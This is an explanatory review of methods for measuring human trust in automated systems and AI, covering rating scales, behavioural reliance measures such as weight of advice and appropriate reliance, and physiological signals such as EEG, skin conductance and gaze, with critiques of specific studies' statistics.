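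In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence that even the unaltered version skews answers towards positive ratings. A constant bias would have little effect on a comparison of two robots, since it would raise both scores, but it could mislead someone who reads a score above 4 as a sign that people trust the robot.

### What arithmetic the ratings allow

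Kohn and colleagues describe ratings of agreement as ordinal, which means the numbers give only an order, like places in a race. A 6 then means more trust than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

This limits what a researcher can conclude from an average. Suppose three people rate robot X at 4, 4 and 4, and three others rate robot Y at 2, 5 and 6. Robot Y has the higher mean, 4.33 against 4. But perhaps ratings above the midpoint are close together in people's minds and ratings below it are far apart, so that 2, 4, 5 and 6 stand for 1, 4, 4.5 and 5. The order is the same, but robot Y's mean is now 3.5, lower than robot X's. Comparing medians avoids this problem, because robot Y's is higher under either set of numbers.

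Changes in trust ratings are even harder to compare than the ratings themselves. If one user's rating falls from 7 to 6 after a failure and another's falls from 4 to 3, we can't conclude from ordinal data that they lost the same amount of trust. A rule such as "each failure halves trust" requires both equal steps between ratings and a true zero. Most models of how trust changes therefore assume more about the ratings than anyone has established, as does the bell curve that Chen and colleagues place around each participant's real trust.

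Researchers usually calculate averages anyway. This is often reasonable when the groups are large and the differences are clear, as they were between the working and failing AIs. It is riskier when a single user's rating moves by one point.

### Why people cannot report their trust at every step

If a robot takes 20 seconds to clear each object from a table, and its partner answers twelve questions after each one at five seconds a question, the partner would spend three quarters of the session on the questionnaire. Answering also takes attention. Workload affects how much people rely on a machine, so the questions could change what people do without changing their trust.

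Most experimenters have waited until the end of a session to ask users how much they trust the robot or AI. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) criticises this "snapshot" view, through which researchers have identified more than two dozen factors that influence trust but learned little about how trust grows and decays from moment to moment. Users also have to summarise the whole session from memory. If a robot dropped a glass early on and worked perfectly afterwards, the rating might reflect the early mistake, the later success or a mixture of both.

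Asking more often creates other problems. A person who has just answered 6 may answer 6 again to be consistent or to avoid rethinking the answer. Others stop reading the questions. Scharowski and colleagues guarded against this in their survey with two items that told people which answer to tick and a question about how carefully they had answered. These checks work in a twelve-minute online survey, but they would probably irritate someone in the middle of a task such as carrying plates.

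Asking users about their trust might also change it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect: answering questions about something can change what people do afterwards. A user who has to rate a robot's honesty, for example, may start to wonder why they are being asked. Schrills and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment with 149 people. Some rated their trust before the first block of tasks, while others did so only before the second and served as a comparison during the first. Some also had a longer questionnaire than others. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

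This result is reassuring about asking once, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The result is also weak evidence about asking every 30 seconds, which gives people many more chances to reconsider.

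### Single ratings, sliders and buttons

The simplest compromise is a single question after each event, such as Muir's item on overall trust. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated drives in an automated car. In one experiment, every driver received a request to take over, but only some experienced a malfunction. Repeated ratings let researchers see when the two groups' trust diverges, which a questionnaire at the end could not show.

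A single question measures trust less precisely than several do. If seven trust items have an alpha of .94, the formula for alpha gives an average correlation between them of about .69. So about 31% of the variation in a typical item comes from noise or that item's wording, compared with 6% for the average of all seven. Razin and Feigh likewise report that short measures vary a lot when people answer them repeatedly, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to detect change.

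A single rating also can't show which part of trust has changed. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a talking robot that sometimes misunderstood them. When communication broke down, people's emotional trust in the robot fell more than their judgements of its reliability.

A slider lets the user report a change in trust as soon as it happens, without being interrupted by a question, but using it takes a free hand and some spare attention. If the slider stays at 70 for two minutes, the user's trust may have been steady, or they may have been too busy to move it. The slider also distinguishes 70 from 71, a difference that probably means nothing to the user.

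Pressing a button takes less effort than filling in a questionnaire. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment by Kaniarasu and colleagues in which people rated their trust when prompted and also pressed buttons to indicate changes in it. Munjal Desai, a robotics researcher, developed a way to turn such presses into one number. At each prompt the user presses "up", "same" or "down", which count as +1, 0 and −1. The running total forms a curve that starts at zero, and the area under this curve is the number that summarises the session.

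The area reflects how long a loss of trust lasts. In a session with five prompts, a user who presses "down" at the first and "up" at the last has a curve of −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, which adds up to −4. A user who presses "down" at the fourth and "up" at the fifth has a total of −1. Both users end where they began, but the early failure lowered the first user's trust for most of the session.

The buttons don't record the user's starting level of trust, so a sceptic and an enthusiast both begin at zero. The buttons also don't record the size of each change. Suppose a robot drops a glass and its user's trust falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The user presses "down" once. Over the next four tasks their trust gradually rises to 0.5, and they press "up" after each one. The recorded curve ends three steps above its starting point, although the user trusts the robot much less than before. This could easily happen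 if people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

Combining the methods makes up for some of their weaknesses. A full questionnaire before and after the session would measure the user's trust at the start and end, and the buttons would show when it changed in between. If a task has only a few slow rounds, a planner can request a rating after each one. Otherwise, an estimator has to rely on occasional ratings and infer trust between them from the user's behaviour.

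### Giving the number a meaning

Behaviour alone leaves the units of trust arbitrary, but a questionnaire can link a score to words. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire on people's readiness to trust a technology. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition by the police and 227 about paying by face or other biometrics. Each person answered the nine items and also chose one of seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". Beltrão and colleagues then set boundaries between the scores that went with each phrase.

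They had to merge the seven phrases into four groups, because in the payment survey people who chose neighbouring phrases often had similar scores. Scores still overlap a great deal between the four groups. The published test statistics imply that the chosen group accounts for about 17% of the variation in scores in the police survey and 16% in the payment survey. A score can indicate which phrase a large group of users would tend to choose, but it predicts any one user's choice poorly. Part of the mismatch may arise because the questionnaire also covers perceived risk and legal protections.

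Beltrão and colleagues suggest that people should ideally trust a technology moderately or mostly, and treat "completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. This is doubtful as a general rule, because whether trust is excessive depends on what the machine can do. It is sensible to trust a pocket calculator's addition completely, but even moderate trust is far too much for a chatbot that ranks 50 above 5000.

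A question with natural units works better for calibration. A questionnaire by Jennifer Ross, for people working with an automated teammate on search and rescue, includes the item "What percentage of responses by Teammate A do you think were correct?" If the user answers 90% and the true figure is 70%, the user overestimates the teammate by 20 percentage points. The answer is a judgement of performance, not trust, but a researcher who also collects a trust rating can work out what that rating means in practice, for instance that users who answer 5 out of 7 expect about eight successes in ten.

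## What people do: experiments on reliance, advice-taking and intervention

Trust ratings are most useful to designers if they predict how people will use a machine. To test whether they do, researchers record ratings and behaviour in the same experiment. The psychologist Neville Moray and his colleagues Bonnie Muir and John Lee ran some of the earliest experiments of this kind, in which people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant.

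### The pasteurisation plant

The plant pumps milk or juice from a vat to a heater. Liquid that leaves the heater at the right temperature counts as output. If it is too cool, it goes round again, and if it is too hot, it burns and is wasted. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the version that Lee and Moray published in 1992, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Ratings were lower when the plant produced less or developed a fault.

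Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, report two experiments with a similar plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it, and trust correlated highly with use. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components. A single question about trust in the whole plant could therefore fail to show that an operator trusts the heater but distrusts the pump.

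Lee and Moray later asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well. In Kohn and colleagues' summary, operators rely on the automation if their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. So if an operator's trust falls from 9 to 7 after a fault while their self-confidence stays at 5, they will leave the pump on automatic and an observer will see no change. Lee and Moray also proposed that operators lean towards manual control but dislike switching between modes. If so, when an operator takes over, their self-confidence probably exceeds their trust by more than a small margin.

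In his doctoral dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a statistical model based on ratings of trust and self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. These percentages are for the whole model, so they do not show how much trust contributed. If one operator always prefers manual control and another always prefers automatic, a model that includes their biases will explain most of the variation between them even if trust has no effect.

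Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from later research that trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely. They cite evidence that the correlation is stronger for more complex combat systems and in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible because someone who cannot check what a machine is doing has little besides trust to guide their decision.

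A recent replication of Muir and Moray's experiment shows that trust can vary while use barely changes. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, trained twelve students to run the plant and analysed data from nine, because the other three let it crash. In some sessions, the pump delivered either 10% more than the operator requested or a randomly varying amount. In some sessions, the flow-rate display had one of the same two errors. Participants rated their trust on a line from 0 to 100.

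Average trust ranged from 73 in the least trusted combination of pump and display to 85 in the most trusted. But participants kept the pump on automatic for almost the same share of the time, 62.9% and 64.0% respectively, perhaps because few of them divided their time between automatic and manual control. The share of time on automatic had a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 48 for shares that average 64%, so participants must have spent most runs almost entirely in one mode. Someone who never uses the manual controls can lose 12 points of trust without any effect on this measure. Nine participants are also too few to rule out a modest relationship between trust and use.

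### What researchers count

Researchers can measure reliance on a machine that works continuously by the share of time users leave it on automatic, but they need other measures for a machine that gives advice or sounds alarms. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Calculation or procedure | Usual sign of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on automatic | Time in automatic mode ÷ total time | High |
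| Intervention rate | Number of takeovers ÷ number of opportunities to take over | Low |
| Agreement | Cases where the person's final answer matches the AI's ÷ all cases | High |
| Switching | Cases where the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where they first disagreed | High |
| Weight of advice | Shift towards the advice ÷ gap between the first estimate and the advice | High |
| Monitoring | Number of checks on the machine's work per minute or per task | Low |
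| Decision time | Time from receiving advice to acting on it | Short |
| Response time | Time from an event, such as an alarm, to the person's reaction | Long |

Trust should shorten decision time but lengthen response time. People who trust advice have less reason to think it over, while people who trust a machine to run by itself may stop paying attention and so react slowly when they need to intervene. Suppose a car's collision alarm sounds and the driver brakes four seconds later. The driver may have trusted the car and stopped watching the road, or may have been watching and doubted the alarm. Kohn and colleagues note that the evidence on response time is mixed and that some researchers advise caution in using it to measure trust.

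Monitoring has better support as a measure of trust. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. But checking takes time and effort, so people may skip it for reasons unrelated to trust. Some experimenters set these demands themselves, for example by making participants wait 30 seconds for each check. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people check more when they have too little to do, so a night-shift operator who looks at a gauge every minute may just be bored.

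Other behavioural measures require people to take a deliberate risk. In the trust game, which experimental economists developed to study trust between people, a participant receives some money and can send part of it to a partner, knowing that the amount may triple. Researchers treat the sum sent as a measure of trust. The game usually takes place after the main task, so it measures the trust that has built up by then but doesn't show how it changed during the task. Researchers can also let participants delegate a task they could have done themselves. Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a stronger signal of trust than reliance, because people can rely on a machine by doing nothing.

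### Agreement and switching

If a person's answer matches an AI's, the person may have followed its advice or reached the same conclusion alone. Suppose a user and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 56.25% of questions and both wrong on 6.25%, so they will agree on 62.5% even if the user never looks at the AI's answers. If both improve to 90% accuracy, they will agree on 82%. A researcher who treated agreement as trust would record a large increase in trust, although the user still ignores the AI.

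Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, collected the data needed to separate these cases. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, given details such as age, education and occupation. Participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. After each of the 16 main trials, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the AI and how much they trusted its prediction. In 29% of the trials where the participant and the AI agreed, the participant rated their reliance below 3.

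Switching avoids the problem by counting only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, but this discards most of the data. A participant who initially agrees with the AI 62.5% of the time disagrees on about six of 16 trials, which is too few to estimate one person's switching rate precisely. Papantonis and Belle could not establish statistically significant differences in switching between their groups for the same reason.

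In one experiment, one group learned that the AI was right 91% of the time when it predicted a lower salary but only 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. On trials where the AI was confident and the case was hard for people, this group switched to the AI's prediction in 89% of disagreements when it predicted the lower salary and 41% when it predicted the higher one. A second group, which did not see these accuracy figures, switched in 60% and 57% of disagreements. Averaged over both kinds of prediction, the groups' switching rates would look fairly similar, although only the first group was using the AI selectively.

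### When trust and reliance diverge

Papantonis and Belle also found that trust ratings were 5.51% higher, and reliance ratings 33.11% higher, on trials where participants switched to the AI's answer than on trials where they did not. They present this as an illustration that trust and reliance differ, but did not test the differences for statistical significance.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Both figures come from ratings, so neither measures behaviour directly. Participants who have just switched to the AI's answer can hardly deny relying on it, so a large increase in the reliance rating is almost inevitable. The trials without a switch also include those where the participant agreed with the AI from the start. People have an obvious reason to trust a prediction that matches their own, which would raise the average trust rating for trials without a switch and shrink the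 difference in trust. Comparing only the trials that began with a disagreement would be fairer and might show a larger difference.

The results on self-confidence are more convincing. When participants were confident in their own answers, their trust ratings were 5% higher and their reliance ratings 7.8% lower than when they were unsure, and both differences were statistically significant. This is probably because people who feel sure of an answer are pleased when the AI confirms it but do not need the confirmation. An estimator that treated lower reliance as lower trust would get the direction of the change in trust wrong in these cases.

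*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes two other experiments that found similar gaps. Wiegmann et al. asked people to estimate the reliability of a decision aid and found that the estimates did not match how people used it. Schmitt et al. had people answer multiple-choice comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot, and found such large differences between stated trust and behaviour that they coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

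Self-confidence also affects reliance, so neither result has to be a paradox. Someone who has not understood a text may accept an answer from a bot they doubt, because a guess would be worse. Someone who expects to do better alone may ignore an aid they consider reliable.

Love and colleagues acknowledge that others have found a strong relationship between ratings and behaviour, but they study only behaviour. They argue that a radiographer's diagnosis matters more than the radiographer's opinion of the software that assisted with it. This is a good reason to measure behaviour in a hospital, but a manager who wants to know why radiographers reject the software's advice would still have to find out what they think of it.

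### Weight of advice

Agreement and switching treat each decision as all or nothing. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards a recommendation. If A is the person's first estimate, R the recommendation and B the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Suppose you estimate that 50% of the dots on a screen are blue. A computer recommends 58%, and you settle on 54%. You have moved 4 of the 8 points between your estimate and the computer's, so your weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if you had stayed at 50% and 1 if you had adopted 58%. Love and colleagues report that experiments typically find an average of about 0.3, which means people favour their own judgement.

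The formula works badly when the first estimate and the recommendation are close together. If your first estimate is 50%, the computer recommends 51%, and your hand slips so that you enter 49%, your weight of advice is −1. Many researchers replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In Love and colleagues' experiment, 26% of the values fell outside this range. Replacing them produced two apparent groups of decisions that were not in the original values, one in which people ignored the advice completely and one in which they adopted it completely.

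An average can also hide how people use advice. Someone who ignores 70% of recommendations and fully adopts the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, as does someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice. Earlier experimenters had found that people mix these strategies. But most experiments include too few decisions to show what any one person is doing, so Love and colleagues gave 89 people 105 decisions each.

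Participants estimated the proportion of blue in a display of blue and orange, saw a recommendation, estimated again, and then saw the correct answer. On a fifth of the trials they made the second estimate without a recommendation, which let the researchers check whether people improved just by trying again. The recommendations were accurate at first, then poor, then accurate again.

| Recommendations | Average error of first estimate | Average error of recommendation | Actual weight of advice | Ideal weight |
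|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 points | 0.75 points | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Poor | 2.91 points | 5.00 points | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 points | 0.75 points | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The ideal weights do not come from Love and colleagues. They follow from a standard rule for combining two independent estimates, which gives the recommendation a weight of

σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(recommendation))

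where σ² is the variance of each estimate's errors. The calculation assumes that people's errors follow a bell curve around the correct answer, so the values are approximate. They suggest that participants gave poor advice about the right weight and good advice far too little.

After the recommendations became accurate again, participants gave them less weight than at the start. Practice had improved participants' own estimates, which could explain part of the drop, but the improvement was so small that the ideal weight hardly changed. Their final estimates were also worse than at the start. Love and colleagues conclude that the period of poor advice had lastingly reduced trust.

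They suggest that trust might be easier to lose than to regain because one wild recommendation contradicts the belief that a source is always accurate. But one accurate recommendation is consistent with the belief that a source is erratic, since even an erratic source is right some of the time.

The lower weight might also reflect higher self-confidence. When the recommendations were poor, feedback showed participants that their own estimates were usually better than the computer's. Someone who remembered this might later rely more on their own judgement without thinking less of the computer. Love and colleagues analysed behaviour, not ratings, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. Scharowski and colleagues accordingly classify weight of advice as a measure of reliance, although many researchers have used it to measure trust.

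Love and colleagues also tested whether people treat surprising advice differently. A recommendation far from your own estimate might make you doubt the computer and move proportionally less, or doubt yourself and move proportionally more. They compared both possibilities with a rule in which people always move the same fraction of the way toward the advice. This rule best described 63 of the 89 participants during the initial period of accurate advice and 50 during the later one. They call this averaging, although the fraction can be anything from none of the distance to all of it.

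The rule was more stable for some people than for others. It was the best fit in both periods of accurate advice for only 36 participants. Nobody consistently doubted the computer when its advice was surprising, and only four people consistently doubted themselves. The fraction is more useful to an estimator than the average weight of advice because it uses all of a person's decisions together. A slip of the hand on one trial therefore has little effect, and a change in the fraction indicates a change in how that person treats the advice.

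### Appropriate reliance

Weight of advice, agreement and switching show how much people rely on an AI, but not whether they should. A high value on any of these measures is good when the advice is accurate and bad when it is not. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

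Ten of the experiments measured reliance using only the advice and the final answer. They counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. But agreement with the AI does not always show reliance on it. A doctor who ignores the AI, makes the correct diagnosis and later learns that the AI agreed would be counted as relying on it appropriately.

Another ten experiments used a method that Schemmer et al. introduced in 2023, which also takes the person's first answer into account. It considers only cases where either that answer or the AI's was wrong, but not both.

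| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

Researchers turn these outcomes into two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial mistakes that they corrected when the AI had the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that they kept when the AI was wrong.

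Suppose Omar and Ines each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of the same AI. Each initially disagrees with it on 30 questions, and the AI is right on 20 of these and wrong on 10. Omar switches to the AI's answer every time, so his relative AI reliance is 100% and his relative self-reliance is 0%. Ines switches on 15 of the 20 questions where the AI is right and on 2 of the 10 where it is wrong, so her scores are 75% and 80%. She relies on the AI less than Omar does, but she gets 23 of the 30 questions right and he gets 20.

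Adding the two scores shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches only when they roll a six on a die will, on average, correct a sixth of their mistakes and keep five sixths of their correct answers. These add up to 100%, as they would at any other rate of random switching. Omar's scores also add up to 100%, because he does not distinguish good advice from bad, while Ines's add up to 155%.

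None of this shows how much either of them trusts the AI. Ines may trust it highly but reject some of its advice because she knows the subject well enough to notice its mistakes. Omar may trust it very little but know nothing about the subject. Even perfectly calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If Omar correctly believes that an AI is right 80% of the time but cannot tell which answers are wrong, he will do best to accept every answer, including the wrong ones.

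Omar's policy is sensible given what he knows, but his relative self-reliance is 0%. A low score can therefore result from blind faith or from a task in which the person can't spot errors. The second possibility is serious because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited people without special expertise. An experimenter could check by giving participants a few of the AI's wrong answers without saying where they came from. If participants can't recognise these as wrong, their failure to reject them during the main task is not evidence of excessive trust.

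Designers may also need different tools to encourage appropriate reliance than to build trust. Raees and Papangelis found that cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they accept the AI's solution, improved appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. Explanations based on examples or on the most important features of a case had no effect. Many of the experiments also included ratings of trust or confidence, but they conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. A persuasive explanation might raise trust in wrong advice as much as in right advice.

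Nearly all these measures assume that the AI recommends a single answer that is either right or wrong. Language models often produce drafts or plans instead, and Raees and Papangelis describe metrics for generative AI as highly under-explored. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter to their landlord and keeps 95% of the words. The tenant may have trusted the chatbot and skimmed the draft, or read every line and removed the only false claim. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could plant several false statements in a draft and measure the share of false statements people remove and the share of true ones they keep. These shares would work much like relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, except that the tenant gives no answer of their own before seeing the draft.

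## What the body shows: brain, skin and eye measurements

A driver whose car is steering itself along a motorway may go twenty minutes without doing anything a computer could count as a decision about the car. The driver's trust can still change in that time, for example if the car drifts towards a lorry and corrects itself. Throughout the drive, sensors can record signals from the driver's eyes, skin and brain many times a second, without the driver having to answer any questions.

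*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) and *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) both present physiological signals as a way to track trust without interrupting the user with a questionnaire. If designers want a machine to explain itself when trust falls, the machine has to detect the fall within seconds.

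### What the sensors record

| Measurement | What the sensor records | Why it might vary with trust | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp, hundreds of times a second | A trusted machine's mistakes may be more surprising | Attention, mental effort, blinking |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweat | Working with a trusted machine may be less stressful | Excitement, anxiety, mental effort, heat |
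| Blood-flow imaging (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, measured with near-infrared light | Doubting a machine may make some brain areas work harder | Perceived risk, mental effort |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | People may check a trusted machine less | How much another task needs looking at |

Most of these signals are linked to trust only indirectly. Li and colleagues report that skin conductance is lower when trust is higher, and interpret the lower conductance as a sign of lower mental load and arousal. But Kohn and colleagues note that pleasant emotions also make people sweat, so a user delighted by a robot may produce a reading similar to that of a user alarmed by it. They advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

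*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring trust continuously with brain sensors. However, the blood flow that these sensors measure also responds to danger. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* reports that the fNIRS signal varied with the risk that drivers perceived in complex traffic. Perceived risk was higher towards the end of the trial, yet drivers reported more trust afterwards than before. The researchers suggest that their questionnaire measured a general readiness to trust automation, which can grow with familiarity even while a particular situation feels risky. An estimator that treated the brain signal as a measure of distrust would have recorded a fall in trust, although the drivers' own ratings rose.

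Gaze is more directly connected to trust, because people usually have to look at a machine to check it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, cite an experiment by Hergeth et al. that found a strong relationship between reported trust and how often drivers monitored the automation. Stites and colleagues describe a similar result with automated parking, where people spent longer watching a system they reported trusting less. In another study of a self-driving golf cart, heart rate, ratings and behaviour hardly agreed. Stites and colleagues suggest this is partly because heart rate reflects stress and workload, and partly because the researchers measured it over a longer period, up to 20 seconds after an incident.

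Even gaze can mislead if the person has something else to look at. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), drivers did other tasks while a car drove itself on real roads. They were especially absorbed in writing on a phone, which the researchers took as a sign that they trusted the car. But the drivers reported less trust in the lane keeping as the tasks became more complicated. Writing a message is hard without looking at the phone, so their gaze may have reflected the demands of the task rather than trust in the car.

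### A brain response to a machine's mistakes

Stites and colleagues looked for a sign of trust in event-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a particular kind of event. A single response is too faint to pick out from the brain's other activity, so researchers average many. The experiment used the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of a row such as HHSHH. The letters on either side can lead them to press the wrong button.

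Twenty-four employees of Sandia National Laboratories did this task themselves and watched a simulated machine learning algorithm do a simpler version. A white S or H appeared on the screen, followed by the algorithm's answer in yellow. Participants watched four blocks of 160 answers. The algorithm was right 60% of the time in two blocks and 90% in the other two. In one block at each accuracy level, the algorithm was also biased towards one letter. For example, it might be right on 80% of S's and 40% of H's. After each block, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 5.

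| Brain response | Time after the algorithm's answer | Larger after errors? | Affected by reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | 125–175 milliseconds | No | No |
| Error positivity | 200–250 milliseconds | Yes | No |
| Late positive component | 500–700 milliseconds | Yes | Yes, with a larger response to the 90% algorithm's errors |

Stites and colleagues interpret the late response as surprise, or the updating of an expectation. The brain produces a similar late wave after almost any rare event that a person is watching for, such as an occasional high note in a series of low ones. The 90% algorithm made only 16 errors per block, while the 60% algorithm made 64. Participants also gave the 90% algorithm higher trust ratings, but the rarity of its errors could explain the late response without trust.

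Comparing people within a block avoids this problem, because they all saw the same number of errors. Three brain responses and four blocks gave twelve correlations with trust ratings, and only one was statistically significant. It came from the biased block at 60% reliability, where people with a larger late response reported less trust (r = −.49). Between algorithms, however, the larger response went with higher trust.

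Even this correlation may be due to chance. Its published p-value of .032 appears to be corrected for only two tests. Correcting for all twelve would raise it to about .19, above the usual threshold of .05.

The experiment followed one by de Visser et al. (2018), who found that people with a larger error positivity reported more trust. A correlation in either direction has a plausible explanation. People who trust an algorithm may be more surprised when it fails, or people who react little to its failures may go on trusting it. A researcher who sees only a large response therefore can't tell whether it indicates high or low trust.

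The experiment also can't show whether any of these responses predicts reliance. Participants never had to decide whether to use the algorithm's answers, and they lost nothing when it was wrong. Stites and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### A classifier for trust and distrust

An earlier study, *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018), tried to build a working trust sensor from EEG and skin conductance. It recruited 48 people and analysed data from 45. Participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. On each trial, the detector indicated an obstacle or a clear road, and the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust" and then learned whether that choice was correct. The detector was always right on reliable trials and right half the time on faulty ones. The analysis used the first 40 trials, which consisted of one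 reliable run and one faulty run.

The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping one-second pieces, about 129 per person, and calculated 149 features of each piece, such as the strength of the brain waves in a certain frequency range. They then trained a program called a classifier to label each piece "trust" or "distrust". One version used the same 12 features for everybody and was right 71.22% of the time on average. Another used features chosen for each individual, about four per person, and was right 78.55% of the time.

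The published error rates imply that between 55% and 60% of the pieces came from faulty trials, so a program that always answered "distrust" would have been right that often, rather than 50% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 100% across people, even with features chosen for each person.

Akash and colleagues trained the classifier with labels based on how the detector was programmed. They labelled all data from reliable trials "trust" and all data from faulty trials "distrust", whichever button the participant pressed. They justified this with a separate online experiment, in which 581 people on average trusted the detector on reliable trials and distrusted it on faulty ones. But an average doesn't show what one person felt on one trial. One laboratory participant took five trials to adjust when the detector's reliability changed, so the labels for those trials were probably wrong.

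The accuracy figures are probably too high as well. Each person did all the reliable trials in one run and all the faulty ones in another, so anything that changed over time, such as boredom or sweat under the electrodes, could help a classifier tell them apart. Half the participants did the runs in the opposite order, but this doesn't solve the problem when each person has their own classifier. The researchers also split the pieces of data randomly between training and testing, although neighbouring pieces overlapped by half a second. Many test pieces therefore contained data that the classifier had been trained on. Training on one day and testing on another would avoid the overlap and make it harder for the classifier to use gradual changes.

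### Gaze and behaviour in a simulated car

Engineers at the University of Michigan thought brain and skin sensors were too intrusive for drivers, so they tried to estimate trust from gaze and behaviour. They put 80 people in a driving simulator with a car that could steer itself but couldn't get round an obstacle. While the car drove, participants searched a second screen for a letter Q among many O's. They earned a point for each Q and lost five if the car had to brake in an emergency. Each drive included 12 events. Some participants received only correct warnings, while others had a mixture of correct warnings, false alarms and missed obstacles.

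Between events, the engineers measured the share of time participants looked at the search screen, the share of time they let the car drive, and how fast they scored points. They assumed that all three would rise with trust. For comparison, after most events they asked participants how their trust had changed, and at the end of the drive they gave them a questionnaire. They then worked backwards from the questionnaire score, counting each step of reported change as three points on a 100-point scale.

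They fitted their model to 76 people and tested it on the other four. The typical error was below 10 points for one person and below 20 for the other three. This is encouraging, but an error of nearly 20 points might be no better than guessing the average for everyone, and four people are too few for a general conclusion.

One of the four drivers reported less trust after a false alarm but then looked at the search screen more, used the automation more and scored faster. The estimate of this driver's trust went up. The driver may have trusted the car less but still wanted the points, which could earn a cash bonus.

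The three measurements are also less independent than the model assumes. Participants were not allowed to search for letters while driving by hand, so switching off the automation tended to lower all three at once. If a driver took over because they enjoyed steering, the model would have counted this as three separate signs of lost trust.

### Labels borrowed from elsewhere

Akash and colleagues based their trust labels on the machine's reliability, and the Michigan engineers based theirs on self-report. Without a direct record of trust, it is hard to know how well a classifier trained on such labels detects trust itself. Suppose the labels match people's real trust 80% of the time, and a classifier matches the labels 79% of the time. The classifier could match real trust anywhere from 59% to 99% of the time. The figure would be 99% if the classifier disagreed with every wrong label, and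 59% if it disagreed only with correct ones.

If the errors in the labels are random, a classifier trained on enough examples may average them out and become more accurate than its labels, although a test against the same labels could not show this. If the errors are systematic, the classifier will probably learn them. For example, if the labels always change as soon as a machine becomes faulty, the classifier will learn to detect faults, even though people may take several trials to lose trust.

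Another drawback of labels based on reliability is that a machine's designers can often get a record of its failures without measuring the user. A brain signal is useful only if it adds something to that record, for instance by distinguishing users who have seen the same failures but trust the machine differently. The within-block comparisons by Stites and colleagues test this, and eleven of the twelve were not significant.

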